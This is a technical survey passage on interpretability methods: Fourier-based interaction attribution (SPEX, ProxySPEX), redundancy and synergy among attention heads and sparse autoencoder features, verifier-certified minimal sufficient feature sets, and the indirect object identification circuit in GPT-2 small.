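F(T) is half the difference between the average score of subsets that keep an even number of the elements in T and the average score of those that keep an odd number. Every subset's score contributes to every Fourier term, so each model call helps estimate all of them. SPEX uses an algorithm designed for cases where most terms are near zero, and it finds the large terms without listing the rest. For 100 elements, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls to find interactions of up to five elements.

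*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of calls by first fitting a cheap substitute for the model:

1. Draw random subsets that keep each element with probability 0.5, and record the model's score for each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these scores. A decision tree divides the subsets by whether they contain one element, then divides each branch by another. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones.
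3. Calculate the Fourier terms of the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Refit the sizes of these terms to the recorded scores if this improves predictions on held-out subsets.

Step 3 needs no further model calls. It starts at the leaves of each tree, where the output is constant, and works back to the first split. If a Fourier term has coefficient a in the branch without element i and b in the branch with it, then in the combined tree that term has coefficient (a + b)/2, and the term that also includes i has coefficient (a − b)/2. For a tree that outputs 1 only when A and B are both present, this gives a constant of 0.25, −0.25 for each element and 0.25 for the pair.

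### The assumption behind the trees

ProxySPEX assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that a large Fourier term for a group comes with large terms for smaller groups inside it. The AND pair is hierarchical, since its pair term and single terms are the same size. The assumption matters because tree-fitting is a greedy search. It needs an element with an average effect of its own for the first split, and an element with an effect inside the branch for each later split.

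Pure parity violates this assumption. Suppose three bits are all 1, and any bit that is removed is set to 0. The output is then 1 when an odd number of bits are kept and 0 otherwise. Adding a bit raises the output in half of the contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so its average effect is zero. Pairwise interactions also average to zero. Apart from the constant, the only Fourier term is the triple, with coefficient −0.5, so no first split reduces the trees' error.

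Three-way parity does satisfy the assumption when the replacement is coin tosses. Its single and pair Möbius terms are zero, but the Fourier terms for the single bits, the pairs and the triple all have size 0.0625. The lower-order Fourier terms are nonzero because each one averages over all contexts, including those where the other bits are present. Forward selection has the opposite difficulty, because a single bit gives a gain when the replacement is zeros but not when it is coin tosses.

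Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on an artificial function, the sum of ten random parities of five elements each, and the trees did poorly, as expected. To check whether real models are hierarchical, they ran SPEX on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each large term, they dropped one element at a time from its group and counted how often the smaller group was also a large term, which averaged above 80 per cent. This measure counts a single element as fully hierarchical whenever the constant is a large term, so the result depends partly on how many large terms are single elements. The check also covered only DistilBERT, a small text model, and CLIP, which matches images to captions, so it is weaker evidence about large generative models.

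### What ProxySPEX found

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and image captions, with 60 to 512 elements per input. They used the fitted interactions to predict the model's score on 1,000 new random subsets, and measured how much of the variation in the score these predictions explained. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. Total time fell by less, about three-fold and five-fold respectively, because fitting the trees also takes time.

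ProxySPEX was on average about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than LASSO, a linear model without interactions that sets small coefficients to zero. It also kept improving with more model calls after LASSO had levelled off. ProxySPEX still needs thousands of calls per input. The most it was given was 8n log₂ n, or 16,384 calls for a 256-word review, compared with 32,896 for a full run of backward elimination.

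The elements can also be training examples. Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 training runs by other researchers, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Some of the strongest redundancies were between very similar images. They also found synergy between images of different classes, which together help place the boundary between those classes.

In an experiment on attention heads, the researchers treated the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the elements. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of these heads, fitted interactions to the results, and used those interactions to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the chosen heads gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO or the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Interactions, especially those between heads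 in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers.

### Three numbers instead of one

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a signed score per pair cannot describe how elements work together. They prove that for three-way parity, with removed bits replaced by coin tosses, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0.25 or −0.25, depending on the output. The zeros hide the three-way interaction, and the nonzero scores look like a pairwise effect that does not exist.

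The pairwise scores are zero only when the maximum order is at least three, as the table above shows. In that case, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP assign the full effect to the triple. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look beyond pairs, but it does not show that these indices miss the interaction.

The alternative proposed by Aghilar and colleagues gives each element three numbers, based on how much it improves the score when added to different sets of other elements:

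- The *unique* part is the element's smallest gain in any context.
- The *redundant* part is its gain when added alone minus its smallest gain.
- The *synergistic* part is its largest gain minus its gain when added alone.

The three parts add up to the largest gain. The unique part is the same minimum that MinShap uses. For the four simple pairs, the method gives:

| Pair | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
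|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, random replacement | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each bit in three-way parity scores 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as a bit in two-way parity. We can tell from these scores that an element needs others, but not which ones or how many.

Aghilar and colleagues tested their estimates on artificial data with eight features whose roles were known. The estimates' correlation with the true roles was 0.98 for the unique part and 0.85 for the synergistic part, but only 0.19 for the redundant part, which suggests that the method is much less reliable for redundancy.

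### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the names task. They replaced each removed head's output with its mean. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so they scored every one. A head's "gain alone" is how much the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names changes when that head is restored and the other nine stay replaced. The table shows four of the heads, numbered by layer and position.

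| Head | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Redundant part | Synergistic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Head 10.0 makes the result worse when it is the only head restored, so forward selection would not add it first, but it raises the score by 0.783 in its best context. Head 9.6 helps slightly by itself but lowers the score by 1.214 in its worst context.

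Aghilar and colleagues conclude that methods that test one head at a time can barely detect heads such as 10.0. Their conclusion applies to restoring one head alone. Single ablation, which keeps the other heads intact, may detect the same head.

The synergistic part is a maximum over 512 contexts, so one unusual context can determine it. It can never be negative, because the head's gain on its own is one of the values compared. It also tends to grow as the study includes more heads. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis from 10 heads to 26, the synergistic part of head 9.9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. They had chosen the original ten to represent five known roles, so the results do not show how common synergy is among the model's 144 heads.

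The pairwise results are also less clear than the paper suggests. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant, and report that they were. But in both groups they mention, average synergy was higher than average redundancy (0.272 against 0.165 in one, 0.200 against 0.039 in the other). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher in both groups.

### How much pairs add for learned features

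In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much interactions matter on average rather than in the most extreme context. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active sparse autoencoder features at one layer and one token. They removed random subsets of these features and left everything else in place, including the part of the activation vector the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They recorded a score such as the gap between the right and wrong answers.

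They fitted two models to 256 subsets per prompt and tested both on 128 further subsets. The first model had a constant and an effect for each feature (17 coefficients), and the second added a term for each pair of features (137 coefficients in total). The 18 settings combined three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six tasks, including verb agreement, factual recall and the names task.

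In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues studied *steering*, which adds feature directions to a model to change its behaviour. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1 8B and scored each by the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the combinations matches the true order, where 1 is a perfect match.

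| Measure | Individual effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average of 18 settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Shortfall of the chosen subset, average of 18 settings | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Rank correlation, steering | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Variation left unexplained, steering | 64% | 39% |

The shortfall is the gap in score between the best of the 128 subsets and the one each fitted model ranked highest, as a share of the range of scores. Including pairs improved the ranking in all 18 settings, but there was little room for improvement because individual effects typically left only 1.5 to 8.2 per cent of the variation unexplained at the layers used for these tests.

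Pairs had much more room to help in steering. The directions went into 16 different layers, so changes in earlier layers could alter the effects of changes in later ones. Accuracy also changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, which can create interactions even when the effects on the underlying scores are additive. Ma and colleagues did not separate these explanations. The improvement varied by subject, and pairs made the ranking worse in 4 of the 14, including law and mathematics.

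Interactions were also stronger in earlier layers. At the earliest layers tested in the three main models, individual effects left 11 to 32 per cent of the variation unexplained. Interactions probably weaken in later layers partly because less computation remains after the intervention. They also depend on the size of the change. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings.

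Interactions depend partly on how researchers divide a network into elements. Ma and colleagues replaced the features with random combinations of them that covered the same directions and had the same total. The unexplained share was higher for these combinations in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B it rose from 2 to 12 per cent, though for one other task the difference was negligible.

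The high synergy among GPT-2 heads is compatible with the nearly additive features in this study, because the studies used different models and elements and summarised the interactions differently. An effect that appears in only one context out of 512 can determine the maximum while adding very little to the average variation.

### When interactions change the choice

A greedy search can fail even when a linear fit leaves only a small share of the variation unexplained. In an AND pair, a linear fit to random subsets explains two-thirds of the variation and ranks both elements highly, but forward selection finds no gain from adding either one alone.

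Redundancy is more likely to make a linear fit select the wrong elements. Suppose A or its copy A′ adds 1 to the score, having both adds nothing more, and C independently adds 0.4. On random subsets, A and A′ each add 0.5 on average, so a linear fit ranks both above C. With a budget of two elements, this ranking selects {A, A′}, which scores 1, although {A, C} would score 1.4. Adding a pair term of −1 for A and A′ corrects this. Pair terms are therefore worth fitting when several elements may carry the same information.

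Fitting pairwise terms also requires enough data. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the pairwise model had 137 coefficients. It improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings with 160 fitting subsets, in 17 with 192, and in all 18 with 224 or more. Comparing the fits with and without pairwise terms on held-out subsets shows whether those terms justify the extra model calls.

### Choosing a small set from the fitted model

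Once the interactions are available, a program can search the fitted model instead of calling the original one. Butler and colleagues convert the Fourier terms to Möbius terms and write the predicted score as

v̂(S) = Σ_R m(R) × (product of xᵢ over i in R),

where xᵢ is 1 if S contains element i and 0 if it does not. They replace each product with a new variable y_R and add constraints that make y_R equal to 1 exactly when every element of R is present. The result is a linear integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with a limit on the number of elements. With a few hundred terms, solving it took negligible time compared with running the language model.

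For the medical tests, the formula is

15a + 13b + 13c − 10ab − 10ac − 7bc + 6abc.

With a limit of two tests, the choices score 18, 18 and 19, so the program picks B and C, the pair that forward selection misses. The program can instead look for a smallest sufficient set by minimising the number of elements while keeping the predicted score at or above τ.

Errors in the fitted model can make the answer wrong, and the model may be least accurate on the small sets that the search is meant to find. Random subsets of a 256-word review almost always keep between 100 and 156 words, whereas a sufficient set for the beer reviews would typically have about ten. High accuracy on random subsets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on sets that small. Sampling smaller subsets would help, but at 4 per cent of the words, a given pair appears together in only about one subset in 600. The program also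 favours sets whose scores the fitted model overestimates. The chosen set therefore has to be tested on the original model to confirm that it is sufficient, and a final pass of single removals can then make it locally minimal.

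## Exact search and certified minimal sets

Running a model on a set of elements tests the set against one replacement for the missing elements, and sampling tests it against many. Neither covers every value those elements could take. A set S is *provably sufficient* if a proof shows that it is sufficient in the robust sense defined earlier:

h(z) = h(x) for every allowed input z that matches x on all the elements in S,

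where x is the original input, h is the predicted class, and the allowed inputs are often those within a set distance of x.

The proof usually comes from a *neural network verifier*, a program that tries to show that a network has a given property throughout a region of inputs. All the experiments in this section used verifiers from the CROWN family, which compute guaranteed bounds on the value of each neuron. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into cases and try again, but it may run out of time.

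### A rule with two explanations

Suppose a lender approves employed applicants who have a good credit record, and unemployed applicants who have both savings and a guarantor. One applicant has all four: a job, a good record, savings and a guarantor. Two subset-minimal sets of facts guarantee the approval:

- {job, record}
- {record, savings, guarantor}, because this applicant would get the loan with or without a job.

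Each set is an abductive explanation, which logicians call a *prime implicant* of the rule. The larger set combines conditions from both halves of the rule, which shows that a prime implicant need not appear in the rule as written.

A fixed replacement gives a different answer. If every missing fact becomes "no", {savings, guarantor} is sufficient, because the applicant then counts as unemployed. The set is not provably sufficient, because the lender refuses an employed applicant with a bad record, whatever their savings. Adding the job to the set makes it insufficient under the fixed replacement. A provably sufficient set stays provably sufficient when an element is added, because fixing that element only rules out some of the values the proof already covered.

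### Removing elements with a verifier

The standard search is a *removal loop*, which goes through the elements once and drops each one only if the verifier proves that the rest of the set is still sufficient.

The search takes n queries for n elements. One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal set because provable sufficiency is monotonic. If the search kept element i, the set at that point was insufficient without it. The final set is a subset of that one, so it must also be insufficient without i. This assumes that the verifier settles every query. If it times out on some queries, the search keeps the elements being tested, and the result is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

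The order of removal affects the size of the result. If the search removes the job first, it ends with {record, savings, guarantor}. If it removes the guarantor and then the savings, it ends with {job, record}. Many programs therefore try removing first the elements that seem to affect the output least, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

### Sets that can flip the prediction

A search for the smallest set can use *flipping sets*, the contrastive reasons mentioned earlier. Changing the elements of a flipping set can change the prediction while everything else stays the same. For the loan applicant, the minimal flipping sets are {record}, {job, savings} and {job, guarantor}. Losing the record leads to a refusal, but losing the job does so only if the savings or the guarantor is lost too.

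Every sufficient set must share an element with every flipping set, much as sufficient and necessary sets had to overlap under the tolerance definitions. Conversely, any set that shares an element with every flipping set is sufficient. If it were not, changing some elements outside it would flip the prediction, and those elements would form a flipping set that shares nothing with it. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the smallest set that shares an element with every flipping set, called a *minimum hitting set*.

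In the loan example, {record} is a flipping set, so every sufficient set must include the record. Because of the other two flipping sets, it must also include either the job or both the savings and the guarantor. The smallest sufficient set is therefore {job, record}.

A program does not need to list every flipping set first. It can proceed as follows:

1. Test the four single elements. Only {record} is a flipping set.
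2. Find the smallest set that meets it, which is {record}. The verifier shows that this is insufficient.
3. Test the three pairs that leave out the record. {job, savings} and {job, guarantor} are flipping sets.
4. Find the smallest set that meets all three, which is {job, record}. The verifier proves that this is sufficient, so the search ends.

No smaller sufficient set can exist, because it would also have to include an element from each of these three flipping sets. Even for an incomplete list of flipping sets, the size of the minimum hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it quickly.

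### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

When the elements outside a set are given one fixed replacement, checking the set takes a single run of the model, but finding the smallest set is still NP-complete. Provable sufficiency requires deciding whether some set of at most B elements preserves the prediction for all values of the others. Under this definition, checking even one set is NP-hard for a neural network.

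Problems that put a "for all" inside a "there is" in this way belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) cites a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest provably sufficient set for a general network is at least as hard as any problem at this level. Under standard assumptions, even with a perfect verifier, the number of queries the search needs cannot be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

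The difficulty appears in small problems too. Refaeli and colleagues tested subsets in order of size on several small networks. The search finished for every input with 8 features, for 14 of 61 heart patients described by 13 features, and for none of 200 loan applicants described by 20.

### Additive networks

The search is much easier when features do not interact. A *neural additive model* uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

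f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For a positive prediction, a feature's worst-case loss is the most its own network's output can fall when that feature takes any allowed value. A set of features is provably sufficient exactly when the worst-case losses of the features outside it add up to no more than the margin, the distance from the score to the decision threshold. Letting the features with the smallest losses vary first therefore gives the smallest sufficient set.

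Suppose the margin is 1.0 and four features have worst-case losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three reduces the margin by at most 0.9, so keeping only the fourth is enough. A removal loop that starts with the fourth feature frees it, then cannot free any other, because even the smallest loss would bring the total to 1.1. It ends with a subset-minimal set of three features.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an exact search. The method uses the verifier to find an interval containing each feature's loss, then keeps halving the intervals until none overlap and the features can be sorted. These queries involve only the small one-feature networks and can run in parallel. A binary search through the sorted list then finds the smallest set in about log₂ n queries to the full model. Sorting takes longer when two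 losses are nearly equal, but the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the amount of data needed to write the model down.

The table shows the average number of features kept and the average time for the exact search and the removal loop. The loop went through the features either in a fixed order or from least to most sensitive.

| Data | Exact search | Loop, fixed order | Loop, by sensitivity |
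|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The removal loop kept about four times as many features as the exact search on Breast Cancer, but with a good removal order it kept almost as few on CREDIT. The exact search was slower on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans.

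Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. However, the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of those sets on CREDIT and 25 per cent on HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a feature's curve, which makes the feature look safe to free when it is not.

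### What happens when features interact

Refaeli and colleagues studied the models between additive and general networks. Their models still add up separate components, but a component can depend on a group of features:

F(x) = b + Σ_T f_T(x_T),

where T runs over the groups. The *order* of the model is the size of its largest group, so an additive network has order one and a model with pairwise interactions has order two.

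Sorting no longer works, because the cost of freeing one feature depends on which others are free, as in the OR pair.

Refaeli and colleagues state a theorem that finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for models of some fixed order. The problem is as hard as for general networks even when the groups stay below a constant size as the number of features grows. The theorem does not specify the order, so it does not establish that pairs are enough to make the problem hard.

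The printed proof also has a gap. It starts from a problem about logical formulas, but the stated conditions limit each formula to a fixed number of variables, so a computer can solve the problem quickly by trying every case. The proof needs corrected conditions, and the theorem may well hold under them.

### Strong sufficiency

One way to make the search manageable is to require *strong sufficiency*, which means the prediction must hold even if each component receives its own value for a missing feature. Ordinary sufficiency only requires the prediction to hold when every component receives the same value for that feature.

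Refaeli and colleagues illustrate the difference with three binary features and the score f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The prediction is positive when the score is at least 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the set contains x₁ and x₃, so only x₂ is free.

| Value of x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both components | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both components | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

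The set {x₁, x₃} is sufficient because the score is 1 for either real value of x₂. It is not strongly sufficient, because the impossible combination in the last row makes the score negative. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

The stricter condition lets the search treat each component separately. For each choice of free features in each component, the verifier bounds the largest fall in that component's output. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when these falls add up to no more than the margin. In the example, freeing x₂ does not lower f₁₂ but can lower f₂₃ by up to 5, which exceeds the margin of 1.

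An integer program then chooses the smallest set. Since the verifier gives bounds instead of exact costs, Refaeli and colleagues solve the program twice, once with the lowest possible costs and once with the highest. If both solutions have the same size, the set found with the highest costs is a smallest strongly sufficient set. If not, they tighten the bounds and repeat. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model.

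The number of bounds depends on the order of the model. A model with 22 features and a component for every feature and every pair has 253 components and 715 non-empty choices of free features. A single component with ten features would have 1,023.

### Separate groups of interacting features

Strong sufficiency is stricter than ordinary sufficiency only because components can conflict on a shared feature. If no two components share a feature, the conditions are equivalent, and the search finds the smallest sufficient set.

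Refaeli and colleagues use this by merging each group of components that overlap, directly or through a chain of others, into one component. In the three-variable example, f₁₂ and f₂₃ both contain x₂, so they merge. The merged component outputs 1 for either value of x₂, so the search now classifies {x₁, x₃} as sufficient.

This is practical when the merged groups are small. Twelve features in three groups of four require 45 bounds, compared with 4,096 subsets of all twelve. But if every pair of features interacts, all the features merge into one group and there is no saving.

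### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets about subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and disease. For each dataset, they trained one model with every pairwise interaction, which they used for strong sufficiency, and another with only small groups of interacting features. Each feature could differ from its original value by at most 0.1, and continuous features had a standard deviation of 1.

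The table gives the average set size as a percentage of the features. For the removal loop, it shows the better of a fixed order and a sensitivity order.

| Data (features) | All pairs: strong sufficiency | All pairs: removal loop | Small groups: exact search | Small groups: removal loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 25.7% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 33.5% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 29.1% |
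| Breast Cancer (30) | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| California Housing (8) | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS (13) | 50.6% | 39.9% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| Diabetes (8) | 10.2% | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| German Credit (20) | 64.9% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| Heart Disease (13) | 29.1% | 27.1% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| HELOC (22) | 38.4% | 72.0% | 21.1% | 55.2% |

Strong sufficiency gave the smallest sets on only four of the nine datasets, so the stricter condition often enlarged the sets by more than the better search shrank them. But it was faster on eight, often by a factor of more than ten. On COMPAS it took 26 seconds on average, compared with 1,806 for the faster removal loop. The exact search on models with small groups gave the smallest sets on all nine datasets and was fastest on all but California Housing and Diabetes.

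Some of the large differences in size may come from time limits. On the German Credit model with all pairs, the fixed-order removal loop finished for only 4 of the 200 applicants. On models with small groups, the exact search gained only 0.1 percentage points on Breast Cancer and California Housing and 0.9 on Diabetes, the three datasets where the removal loop ran fastest.

A comparison with *VeriX+*, which can free a whole block of features with one query, also suggests that the main advantage of strong sufficiency is speed. On Adult, the VeriX+ sets averaged 25.5 per cent of the features, and the strongly sufficient sets averaged 25.7 per cent. But VeriX+ solved 7,562 of the 9,769 cases, with a median time of 332 seconds, while strong sufficiency solved 9,665, with a median of 18 seconds.

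On Breast Cancer, the average size of 1.6 per cent of 30 features is about half a feature, so the smallest set must be empty for many patients. An empty set means the verifier has proved that no change within the allowed distance can flip the prediction, but it does not show which features the model uses. On Heart Disease, allowing the continuous features to vary over their whole range in the training data raised the average size under strong sufficiency from 29.1 to 61.2 per cent.

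For one heart patient, the strong sufficiency method returned five features, including chest pain type and resting ECG, while the sensitivity-based removal loop kept eight. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no set of four or fewer features is enough, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient sets. A smaller set could still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues compared additive models with models that include interactions on four datasets, and the models with interactions were somewhat more accurate on three. On California Housing, accuracy was 86.2 per cent for the additive network, 87.8 per cent with small groups and 88.9 per cent with all pairs. Explanations for the models with interactions took much longer to find, averaging 26 to 243 seconds depending on the dataset, compared with 1 to 6 seconds for additive networks.

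Higher orders soon became impractical. On Bike Sharing, going from order two to order four raised accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent, but the exact search then finished within the one-hour limit per input for only 32 per cent of inputs.

### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues applied the same ideas to components inside image classifiers. Their elements are neurons in a network for handwritten digits, and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in three others. They certify two properties of a circuit:

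- *Input robustness* means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, with fixed values for the removed components.
- *Patching robustness* means that the circuit stays within δ of the full model on chosen inputs, whatever values the removed components take when the full model runs on any input in a region.

Standard verifiers handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs, and the components removed from the circuit take their values from the full model's half.

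The table compares circuits from two removal loops, one that tested only sampled inputs and one that used the verifier. Robustness is the share of circuits that pass the test over the whole region. For the certified circuits, it is 100 per cent by construction.

| Data | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
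| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits had only one to three more components on average than the sampled ones, so the sampled circuits failed mostly because they lacked a few components. Sampling took less than a second, while certifying patching robustness took from 176 seconds on TaxiNet to 5,409 on CIFAR-10. The patching-robust circuits were about the same size as those found with zero or mean replacement, and on MNIST they were smaller, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2.

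Unlike a provably sufficient set of inputs, a circuit can stop matching the model when it gains a component, as the six-component network showed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a circuit has to satisfy both properties at once and two conditions hold. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the region of inputs being tested, and any mixture of component values from different inputs must count as an allowed replacement. Adding a component then only fixes that component at a value that the proof for the smaller circuit already covered. The removal loop therefore ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The condition on mixtures is demanding, because components that respond to the same input often vary together, and a given mixture may not arise from any single input.

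The counterpart of a flipping set in circuits is a *blocking set*, a group of components such that any circuit that leaves out all of them fails. Under the same conditions, the smallest circuit is the minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, so their hitting sets mainly give lower bounds on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the removal loop's circuit matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. In others, the verifier confirmed that the hitting set was itself a valid circuit.

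### How far verification scales

The main limit on all these methods is the verifier. According to Hadad and colleagues, current tools can routinely certify moderately large image networks, and the best can handle millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. None of the three studies certified a minimal set for a language model.

Restricting the architecture reduces the number of queries but limits which models the method can explain. Refaeli and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network, detecting its strongest interactions and fitting an additive model that contains only those interactions. On the Diabetes and Heart Disease datasets, this produced merged groups of at most four features, and the exact search solved every case. Accuracy fell from 75.3 to 72.7 per cent on Diabetes and from 86.9 to 83.6 per cent on Heart Disease. The certificates apply to the fitted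 model, so they do not guarantee that the same features determine the original network's predictions.

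## Minimal circuits inside language models

Verifiers still don't work well on transformers, so researchers test circuits in language models on sample prompts. Much of this work goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the names task. Researchers later automated the search, often checking their results against the hand-traced circuit. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

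### The circuit for the names task

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences for this task from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

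A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this.

| Role | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
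| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

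Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they call *path patching*. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the output only along paths that bypass every other head. A large fall in the score gap meant that the head affects the output directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and repeated this step back towards the input.

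The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal lowered the score gap by 4.54, and reversing the identity signal lowered it by 1.78. Reversing both lowered it by 6.71, close to the 6.32 total of the separate reductions, so the two effects are nearly additive.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

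The 26 heads are not enough by themselves to reproduce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had kept all the feed-forward blocks. When they removed all but the first, the score gap fell to −1.1.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The score gap fell by only 5 per cent because changes in other heads' behaviour compensated for the loss. One of the negative name movers even started raising the score of the right name.

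They labelled eight of the compensating heads as backups, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend more to the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be why models compensate for removed components. This training technique switches off random parts of a network, which rewards spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that a language model trained without dropout also compensated for removed layers, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

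### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. Let M be the set of all heads, C the circuit, and F(S) the average score gap when only the heads in S keep their original values.

*Faithfulness* compares F(C) with F(M). The difference was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, which gives the 87 per cent mentioned earlier.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

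|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms, either of which can do the task, and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is faithful, but removing that mechanism from both leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with a working alternative.

*Minimality* requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference in at least one context. For each head there should be some set K for which

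|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. This is weaker than local minimality. A circuit that contains both arms of an OR is not locally minimal, because either arm can go. But each arm matters once the other is missing, so the circuit passes this test. The definition has to allow this if a circuit is to include backups. All 26 heads passed, though some only just: for backup head 9.0, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1 per cent of the model's full score gap.

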